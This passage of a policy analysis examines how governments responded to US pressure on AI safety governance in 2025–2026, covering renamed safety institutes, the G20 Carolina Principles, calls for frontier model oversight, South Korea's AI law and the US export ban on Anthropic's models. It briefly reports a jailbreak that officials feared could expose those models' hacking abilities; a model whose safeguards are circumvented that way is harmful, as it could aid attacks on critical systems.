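| British institute | AI Security Institute | About $65 million a year | About $80 million a year |
| American institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | About $10 million a year | About $10 million a year |
| Canadian institute | Canadian AI Safety Institute (unchanged) | C$50 million over five years | A further C$50 million |

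Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) gives the American figure for 2026 and puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million for Britain. Rounding and exchange rates could account for much of the apparent British increase, but there is no sign of a cut. The American budget was small to begin with and has stayed about the same through two changes of name.

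Britain dropped the word "safety" from its AI institute's name four months before the United States did, so it can't have been copying the American name. It may have been anticipating what the new administration wanted to hear. The government said at the time that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which narrowed its remit. But the institute kept working on the danger people usually have in mind when they talk about AI safety. In July 2025 it was raising money for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the Government of Canada (2025) announced a contribution of C$1 million. In November 2026 it sent Burnham a letter about AI systems that might improve themselves without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view that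 "current safety techniques have significant limitations".

The institute's main weakness also remained after its name changed. Britain had never had a legal right to test models, so the change in Washington did not cause this weakness. Eight developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the institute check their models before launch, but The Logic reported in 2024 that it had trouble getting access to them. Two years later, Burnham was still only asking companies to be open and offering them the institute's help.

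Canada is a better test of coercion than Britain because it sells most of its exports to the United States and was in a trade dispute with it. The Canadian government was still calling its institute the Canadian AI Safety Institute in December 2026, although the institute is sometimes described as renamed. Its original budget was C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage*. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reports that the government promised another C$50 million to expand the institute in June 2026, before the hacking incidents. If the new money is also spread over five years, the institute's annual budget will double. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) said the institute would use its expanded capabilities for "transparent evaluations of AI models".

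In September, President Trump said he would start calling AI "super intelligence". When reporters asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, for a reaction, he said "Canadians are not enthusiastic at all about renaming things", according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. A quarrel with Washington might make a Canadian government more attached to something Washington dislikes, so Canada's refusal to follow doesn't prove that American pressure would fail against a friendlier country.

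South Korea and Japan are friendlier with the United States and depend on it for defence as well as trade. Both kept "safety" in their institutes' names, and ten months after the Paris summit Japan's cabinet adopted a plan to expand its institute. On 8 July 2026 the Korean institute agreed with the Canadian one to share methods and tools for testing advanced models. The Korean institute's director, Myuhng-Joo Kim, described it as a "sherpa" rather than a regulator in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). Australia went further by announcing a new AI Safety Institute in November 2025, when the United States was no longer asking anyone to found one, which is stronger evidence against coercion than the survival of an older institute.

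### The network without "safety"

At a meeting in San Diego, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed to rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain is its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

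The network's purpose changed somewhat along with its name. In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said its members aimed to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to "suggest solutions" that would minimise harm. The later name reflects only the first of these aims. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* likewise describes a network that has refocused on the science of evaluation.

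When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, its members were still the ten founders, including the United States. By then it had finished its first guidance for outside testers, which explains how to choose a benchmark, make two evaluations comparable and draw out a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the guidance builds on a publication by the American agency NIST. Members also wrote their own papers, including one in which Canada argues that evaluators should publish their methods but hold back details that would help someone build a weapon.

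The network produced its first common guidance after the American reversal, and used American technical work to do it. The most plausible explanation for the new name is that it made membership comfortable for a government that disliked the old one. But no one has published an American request for the change, and a group that mostly discusses benchmarks might have chosen a plainer name anyway. If Washington did want the change, the result was roughly the reverse of nominal adoption, since the members dropped a word from the name but kept most of the work.

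### New Delhi

India hosted the next summit after Paris, in February 2026. In November 2025 its prime minister, Narendra Modi, had called for a global compact on AI while addressing G20 leaders in Johannesburg. The compact would include effective human oversight, safety by design, transparency and strict bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism, according to The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*.

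The New Delhi Declaration was much milder. It refers to voluntary measures led by industry, a voluntary charter on access to AI and several collections of shared tools. Eighty-eight countries endorsed it, including China, Russia and the United States. The United States had refused to sign in Paris. The day before the declaration was adopted, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) notes that Kratsios spoke at a session on American AI exports. In the same speech, he reminded the hosts that Trump had scrapped an export rule that put India in a "second tier".

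This looks like a threat and an offer made together, followed by a text the United States could accept. But India also wanted many signatories, and any declaration that China, Russia and the United States all endorse is likely to be mild. Modi also may not have expected a compact within three months. American pressure probably limited what the summit could agree on, but the other explanations are plausible enough that the New Delhi summit is only weak evidence of this on its own.

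### What the G20 ministers agreed to in North Carolina

The G20 meeting of September 2026 is a more useful case because both the American demand and the resulting text are public. Before the meeting, the White House said it would press members not to create new bodies to regulate AI. On 1 September, Kratsios told the delegates that countries signing the Carolina Principles had agreed to avoid writing entirely new regulations for AI. According to The Indian Express, he told reporters that China had signed, but he did not give them a copy of the document. Over the next two days, accounts of the Principles often made them sound stronger than the text.

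| The claim | What the published text contains |
|---|---|
| The Principles call on members to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI (The Star) | No clause on regulatory bodies |
| Signatories agreed to avoid entirely new regulations for AI (Kratsios) | An aim to "focus any new regulation on novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address |
| Members will rely on existing rules rather than create new requirements (MeriTalk) | An aim to apply existing sector-specific rules "where appropriate" |
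| "All 20 countries" agreed (Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick) | A statement by the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill" |

The first claim comes from *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg report published in The Star, which called the outcome a win for the Trump administration and Silicon Valley. MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* leaves the words "where appropriate" out of its summary but quotes them a few paragraphs later.

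The G20 text lists 24 aims for emerging technologies in general and never uses the words "artificial intelligence" or "safety". It calls on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty", while leaving room for international discussions. Several aims would suit a government that wanted more regulation. One is to use the results of real-world tests to inform "the revision or development" of rules. Another is to update existing frameworks when they no longer fit the technology, which could equally justify tightening or loosening them.

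The United States got some language it wanted. Ministers aim to consider what is lost by delaying a technology when they judge a rule, and to offer supervised exemptions from some regulations. In the longer ministerial statement adopted alongside the Principles, the G20 (2026) also affirms that consumers "will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through market competition. An official who wants to stop a new AI law could quote any of this. But in the same statement, members commit only to building "our own sovereign policy frameworks informed by" the Principles.

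The agreed text does not include the United States' public demand for no new regulators. Lutnick said that reaching consensus had taken an "enormous amount of work", so other members may have negotiated it out. It's also possible that American officials never put it in a draft and described the result in the terms they would have preferred.

Every member supported the Principles, which Kratsios said could apply "within any legal system", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). China could sign while reviewing AI services before launch, and the EU could sign with its AI Act in force, so neither signature shows a change of plan. In Putnam's terms, the text fell inside every member's win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home. This is easiest to achieve when a text asks for very little.

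Nineteen days later, leaders or ministers from six G20 members (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa, Türkiye and the EU) signed a call for mandatory testing of advanced models, which the Principles did not forbid.

As of early December 2026, only the ministers have agreed to the Principles. The text goes to the leaders for formal adoption when they meet near Miami on 14–15 December.

### Governments that went the other way

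Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN on 21 September. It asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for evaluators to judge the risks. It asks governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain thresholds. Støre compared this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

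Washington was asking for nearly the opposite. Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, and Kratsios told the Security Council that talks must not "drift toward global governance", The Irish Times reported. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, called the administration and its allies lonely.

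The 22 signatories of the call for global oversight of frontier AI models represented twenty countries and the EU, or about a tenth of the UN's members. The call is not binding, creates no agency and doesn't specify its thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Japan and South Korea did not sign. Their absence is consistent with coercion, but also with the preference for voluntary rules that Japan settled on years earlier. Britain and France did not sign either, and ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that they would rather lead their own initiative than join someone else's.

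Norway, Finland and Australia signed the call but still cooperate with the United States in other areas. They belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for AI and semiconductors. The Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* presents membership as good for both the economy and security. These governments accepted American leadership where they stood to benefit, but not on testing, where following it would have meant doing less about a risk they had just read about in the news. The hacking incidents explain the call better than any shift in American power does, and the call's text refers to them directly.

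Singapore went further than the call. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that countries should consider "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", modeled on the climate convention, and perhaps an institution to set technical standards. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore signed the call because AI risks cross borders. Singapore has followed American work on AI standards closely and has no AI law that binds developers, so it had little to gain from provoking Washington.

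The European Commission's powers to investigate developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, a month before the EU joined the consensus in North Carolina. The Commission had earlier proposed delaying another part of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, but European companies had also asked for a delay, so the proposal isn't clear evidence that it was yielding to the United States. Some critics think the EU's problem is a lack of will. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, argued that a global agreement would take years and that the EU could restrain the leading developers now by enforcing its existing laws.

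France produced its own text on 9 November. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. The document lists the efforts it builds on, including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Norwegian and Finnish call, but does not mention the Carolina Principles, which France had agreed to two months earlier. It would have been a natural place to cite the Principles if officials were starting to treat them as a reference point.

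OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacked enforcement power. American companies again signed a safety text abroad, this time without their own government taking the lead.

### Canada's board and Britain's compact

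Canada has proposed a "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations, and which Prime Minister Mark Carney once chaired. AI minister Evan Solomon told reporters in September that the new board would evaluate models before release and that he had discussed it with his G7 counterparts. By 3 December he was saying the board was urgently needed but would not confirm that it would be set up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

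Britain has the more concrete plan, because it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27–28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its proposed terms: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI must serve the public and stay out of the wrong hands. The British institute is due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit.

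Burnham has tried not to make this a choice between Britain and the United States. In a speech to the UN in September, he called Britain an honest broker, said its institute worked side by side with the Americans, and announced a new AI partnership with Washington to protect critical infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). He also recalled that small G20 working groups had helped settle common principles after the 2008 financial crisis. Britain has meanwhile widened its work with Canada. In October the two governments agreed to cooperate on security standards and to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

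The chair of the G20 controls the agenda but still needs consensus. That requirement weakened the Carolina Principles, and it now helps Washington. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Unless that view changes, Burnham will probably have to choose between a compact with real duties and one the United States will sign. The United States also chairs the G7 in 2027, so for a year the G7 and G20 may ask some of the same governments for different things.

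### China's course

China has supported nearly every side of this argument. The Star lists it among the backers of the Carolina Principles. Three weeks later, its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called in the Security Council for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". Kratsios warned against global governance at the same meeting. China did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish call.

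These positions conflict less than they appear to. The Principles affirm national sovereignty and are not binding, so Beijing gave up nothing by signing them. A UN framework built on consensus would give China a veto. The Norwegian and Finnish call is for independent evaluators with real access to companies' models, a form of outside scrutiny that neither China nor the United States has been willing to accept.

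Beijing has also been building institutions, and it proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, a few months after the Paris summit. Twenty-nine countries have signed the founding agreement, more than belong to the network of institutes. Fu told the Security Council that countries should be free to choose their AI technology and criticised "exclusive small circles", meaning groups such as Pax Silica. Beijing is recruiting members by making offers, which appeal most to governments that the American-led groups have left out.

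It isn't clear that China is spreading safety practices along with its influence. Its most successful export is cheap models that anyone can download, and a ministry can use one without adopting any Chinese rule. There is little public evidence that another government has copied China's prerelease reviews, though Schwab and colleagues did not design their survey to look for this. A better test would compare the AI laws that the new organization's members had before and after joining with Chinese regulations, clause by clause.

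China got one safety measure from the United States in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington and the two governments agreed to set up a hotline to warn each other of high-risk AI incidents. Trump played it down, telling reporters that "we didn't spend that much time talking about it" and that a country in the lead has no reason to open up.

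## Tariff threats and control over access to AI models

The G20 can ask its members not to regulate AI, but it can do little to a member that refuses. The United States has stronger tools when it deals with one government at a time. It can threaten tariffs on that country's exports, and in June 2026 it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most advanced models. There is now one recent case of a response to each, since South Korea wrote the detailed rules for its AI law during a tariff dispute and American allies had to react to losing the models.

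### A grace period in the middle of a trade dispute

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, the month before President Trump returned to office. The science ministry then spent a year on the decree that fills in the law's details. It settled on a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally investigate or fine companies only after serious harm, such as a death. MLex's *Trump trade policy now big issue for South Korea's AI policy making* reported that American trade policy was becoming a significant issue for the people working on the decree, so the grace period could have been a concession to Washington.

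A timeline is a quick way to check. Lee gives the dates of the steps in the law, and *What May Be Driving Trump's Latest Tariff Threat Against South Korea* (Ramage, 2026) gives the dates of the steps in the dispute.

| Date | AI law | Trade dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Companies ask for more time | |
| July 2025 | | The two countries agree on a 15% tariff |
| 25 August 2025 | | Trump threatens countries that "discriminate against American technology" |
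| 8 September 2025 | First draft decree mentions a possible grace period | |
| November 2025 | New draft sets the period at a year or more | Joint fact sheet promises fair treatment of American companies |
| 22 January 2026 | The act takes effect | American investors file claims against South Korea |
| 26 January 2026 | | Trump threatens a 25% tariff |

The threat of 26 January can't explain the grace period, because the ministry had raised the idea more than four months earlier. The August threat is a more plausible cause, since it came two weeks before the first draft. But companies had been asking for more time since early 2025, and one lawmaker wanted to delay the whole act until January 2029. Lee credits the companies' requests and delays to the EU's own AI Act. With the EU running late, South Korea had little reason to hurry its own industry. In a survey that December, 98% of 101 Korean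 AI startups did not feel ready to comply.

The Americans also seem to have had other grievances. Before the 2025 trade talks, several dozen members of Congress asked the administration to challenge South Korea's bills on online platforms and the powers of its competition regulator. In January 2026 Trump blamed the South Korean parliament for failing to pass legislation on the trade deal, which included a $350 billion investment fund. Ramage suspects that a dispute over Coupang, an online retailer based in Seattle, also played a part. The Korean government had opened an investigation after a data breach at the company, and some of its American investors asked the US trade representative to impose trade remedies. Section 301, the law behind many of the old disputes with Japan, exists for complaints of this kind.

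*Where Sovereignty Meets Statecraft*, a CSIS analysis by Luck and Gray, also describes a dispute over platforms. It cites a report that the trade representative's office cancelled a meeting because of South Korea's "digital regulations and actions against U.S. tech firms". Neither analysis lists the AI Basic Act among the grievances. Ramage's institute has registered in Washington as an agent of a South Korean public corporation, so it may be inclined to take Seoul's side. But that inclination would also give it good reason to warn about an AI law that put the country's exports at risk.

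In the joint fact sheet of November 2025, the two governments promised that American companies would not "face unnecessary barriers in terms of laws and policies concerning digital services". A lawyer could still argue that this phrase covers the AI law. A complaint about the law in one of the trade representative's reports on foreign trade barriers would be better evidence of pressure, if it dated from before September 2025.

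The US Commerce Department's export advisers have treated the act as a matter of compliance. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* contrasts the law with the "more prescriptive" European model and advises American companies to write notices in Korean, label AI-generated content and, if they are large and have no Korean office, appoint a local representative. These officials' job is to help exporters, so their calm tone doesn't rule out complaints from the US trade representative.

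The grace period also does little for American companies. The largest fine in the act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The duty to appoint a representative applies to foreign companies with annual revenue of at least a trillion won, among others, and for a company that size the fine is at most 0.003% of revenue. Foreign companies do gain something, because failing to appoint a representative is one of only four offences that carry a fine. But if the ministry had mainly wanted to please Washington, it could have dropped this duty, which only foreign companies have to meet. The grace period helps a startup with ten employees more, because a $20,000 fine and a year of inspections would be a greater burden on it.

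So the grace period was probably a response to Korean companies, though it also suited American ones. Officials may have had tariffs in mind when they chose a full year over, say, six months, even if nobody in Washington asked them to.

American pressure did affect South Korea's regulation of online platforms. According to Luck and Gray, trade tensions led the country to give a broad competition bill, the Online Platform Act, lower priority than a narrower bill on how platforms treat the merchants who sell on them. Legislators also discussed removing "Online Platform" from a bill's title. The head of the competition regulator then said it would strengthen existing enforcement instead of seeking new rules for platforms. As a result, Washington may face enforcement decisions that are harder to predict than the requirements of a written law.

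### Access as a favour, then a ban

Washington first used access to models as a reward. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Governments also wanted it, so they could find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Japan Today's *Japan seeks access to Anthropic AI amid cyberattack concerns* reported in May that Japan was negotiating with Anthropic and preparing "the necessary environment" to use the model.

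On 12 May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that Japan would get access within two weeks to Mythos, an AI model made by the private company Anthropic, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. Three weeks later, on 3 June, the Japanese government said that it and some banks now had access, and Katayama said it would be "unacceptable" for Japanese financial institutions to fall behind those of other countries (Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*).

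Nine days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreigner could use its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The rule covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could not screen out foreigners at short notice, and it switched both models off for everyone.

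Officials worried that a reported way around the models' safeguards could have exposed the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic called it a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the government had given only verbal evidence of it, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. The legal theory was new. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) contrasts the order with the administration's earlier, openly "hands off" approach to AI exports.

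Allies got no better terms than rivals under the order. According to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026), it applied equally to Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy, all of which have intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington.

The ban lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said the government had approved a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026) dates the end of the order to 30 June. By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce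 Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

There is no sign that Washington told other governments what they could do to regain access to the models. The order is therefore a poor example of coercion, which requires a condition that the other side can meet. Suppose that access to a model is worth 10 to a government and that a secure testing facility costs 4. If building the facility raises the chance of access from 20% to 80%, the expected gain is 6, which is more than the facility costs. If the chance is 50% either way, the facility adds nothing, and the government would do better to spend the 4 on a model of its own. A ban on all foreigners, whatever their governments do, gives those governments the same reason to seek alternatives.

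### American tests that others can't see

Meanwhile, the United States was expanding its own testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had made agreements with the government, which had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The executive order that set up the voluntary 30-day review followed on 2 June. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which are powerful enough for the scheme. The scheme does not authorise a mandatory licence, but ten days after the order the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic under export law.

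The voluntary scheme soon became harder to refuse. Later in June, officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request to an American company before a release. In July, CNBC's sources said that a new programme, Gold Eagle, would let the White House decide which companies could use new models, while a White House official insisted that participation was voluntary (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026) reported that the government was also negotiating with AI companies over release standards that would clarify who gets access abroad.

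A foreign government that wanted to copy this system would struggle to find out what it is. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules".

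The work of the government's testing centre has also become harder to follow. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports, and that it has had no permanent head since its second director of the year resigned. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

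A Japanese advisory council can't debate a classified test, and a ministry can't include it in a draft guideline, though allies may learn more in private. For now, other governments can copy only the general idea that the state should examine a model before release, which Britain had first. The American tests also leave out open models, which anyone can download, according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*. A government that lost access to American models would probably turn to these open models.

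A newer agreement between the administration and the companies is easier to copy, because the White House has published some of its deadlines. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later. Another government could ask the same companies for the auditor's findings.

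### How the allies responded

Britain had a lot to lose because its institute's standing depends on testing American models. At the start of September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received access. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A senior US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that the news came out while Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the UN promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety.

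Washington backed down in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* reported that the institute would keep its early access and had also received Gemini 4 Argon, a model Google had withheld from the public over safety concerns. Narayan planned to argue in the same speech that Britain should develop more technology itself, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The dispute doesn't seem to have made Britain more cautious about contradicting Washington, since Burnham launched the campaign for a Manchester Compact in November.

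In Japan, the safety institute's Tokyo contractor is building an environment for evaluating the most advanced models, and planning how officials could safely test future models like Mythos. This is probably the best example of access spreading a safety practice. A developer has an obvious reason to want a secure facility before it hands over a model that can find its way into a bank. But Japan was already preparing to use Mythos in May, when Washington was offering access, so the offer explains this work better than the June ban does. (The Japan AI Safety Institute also has an open-source tool called the AI Safety Evaluation Environment, but that is a separate project from September 2025.)

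Japan's other steps are also hard to attribute to the ban. About a week after the ban began, the government was circulating a draft revision of its AI plan that promised more cooperation with foreign agencies and developers on AI risks, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. Officials had probably written most of the draft before the ban.

Japan's Digital Agency planned to compare three Japanese models with foreign ones in blind tests from September to November, before deciding what the government should buy from 2027 (eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026)). The plan could be insurance against another cutoff. But the Japanese models run on Sakura's cloud, and Sakura's head was on the AI Strategy Council in 2023, when members were already asking for more domestic computing power. Japan also kept seeking more from the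 Americans. In November it planned to ask American AI companies for early data on software vulnerabilities (iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*).

The News International also reported, a week after the ban, that French and German intelligence agencies had turned to European companies. Intelligence agencies rarely change suppliers that fast, so the ban may only have strengthened the case for plans they already had.

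The hope of getting access therefore seems to have improved safety practice more than the fear of losing it. The cutoffs mostly strengthened the case of people who already wanted domestic AI. Safety work and domestic AI development can also support each other, because a facility that can safely test Mythos can test a Japanese model too.

### Selling the whole package

The United States also wants other countries to buy American AI as a complete package. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to promote exports that combine chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. One of the order's stated aims was to get other countries to adopt American standards and governance models along with the technology.

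A package could spread some practices without pressure. A hospital that buys an American system also gets its security settings and test methods, and the local regulator may find it easier to accept these than to develop its own. Light regulation is harder to export this way, because a country can buy the system and still pass a strict law.

The programme has so far produced mostly promises. In a technology deal, the United States and South Korea agreed to promote AI exports "across the full stack of AI hardware, models, software, applications, and standards", as Luck and Gray quote it. But the deal covers Korean exports as well as American ones, and South Korea has kept its AI Basic Act. It isn't clear that any buyer has changed its AI rules because of the programme.

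The June order made these packages harder to sell. A country that runs its hospitals and banks on American models has to trust that they will remain available. It also has other suppliers. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one benchmark, according to The Next Web. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, warned that other countries "won't play by our rules" if the United States held its own companies back.

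### Demands that Washington has not made

The dates in these two cases can rule out some causes. For example, they show that the January tariff threat did not cause the Korean grace period. They can't show how much Korean officials worried about tariffs in the summer of 2025, or what Japan would have built if Bessent had offered nothing. There is also no country with the same AI law and the same startups as South Korea, but no trade dispute, to compare it with.

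A larger gap is that Washington used neither tariff threats nor control over model access to demand a particular AI safety rule. It threatened South Korea mainly over investment and platforms, and it cut off Anthropic's foreign users because of a flaw in a product. Offering lower tariffs in return for repealing an AI law, or early access to models in return for a secure testing facility, might work much better.

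The Korean grace period could end as early as January 2027. If the ministry extends it after more complaints from startups and none from Washington, the domestic explanation will look stronger. Japan's facility will face a harder test the next time the United States restricts a model. If Japan keeps its access because it can store and test the model safely, other governments will have a reason to build similar facilities.
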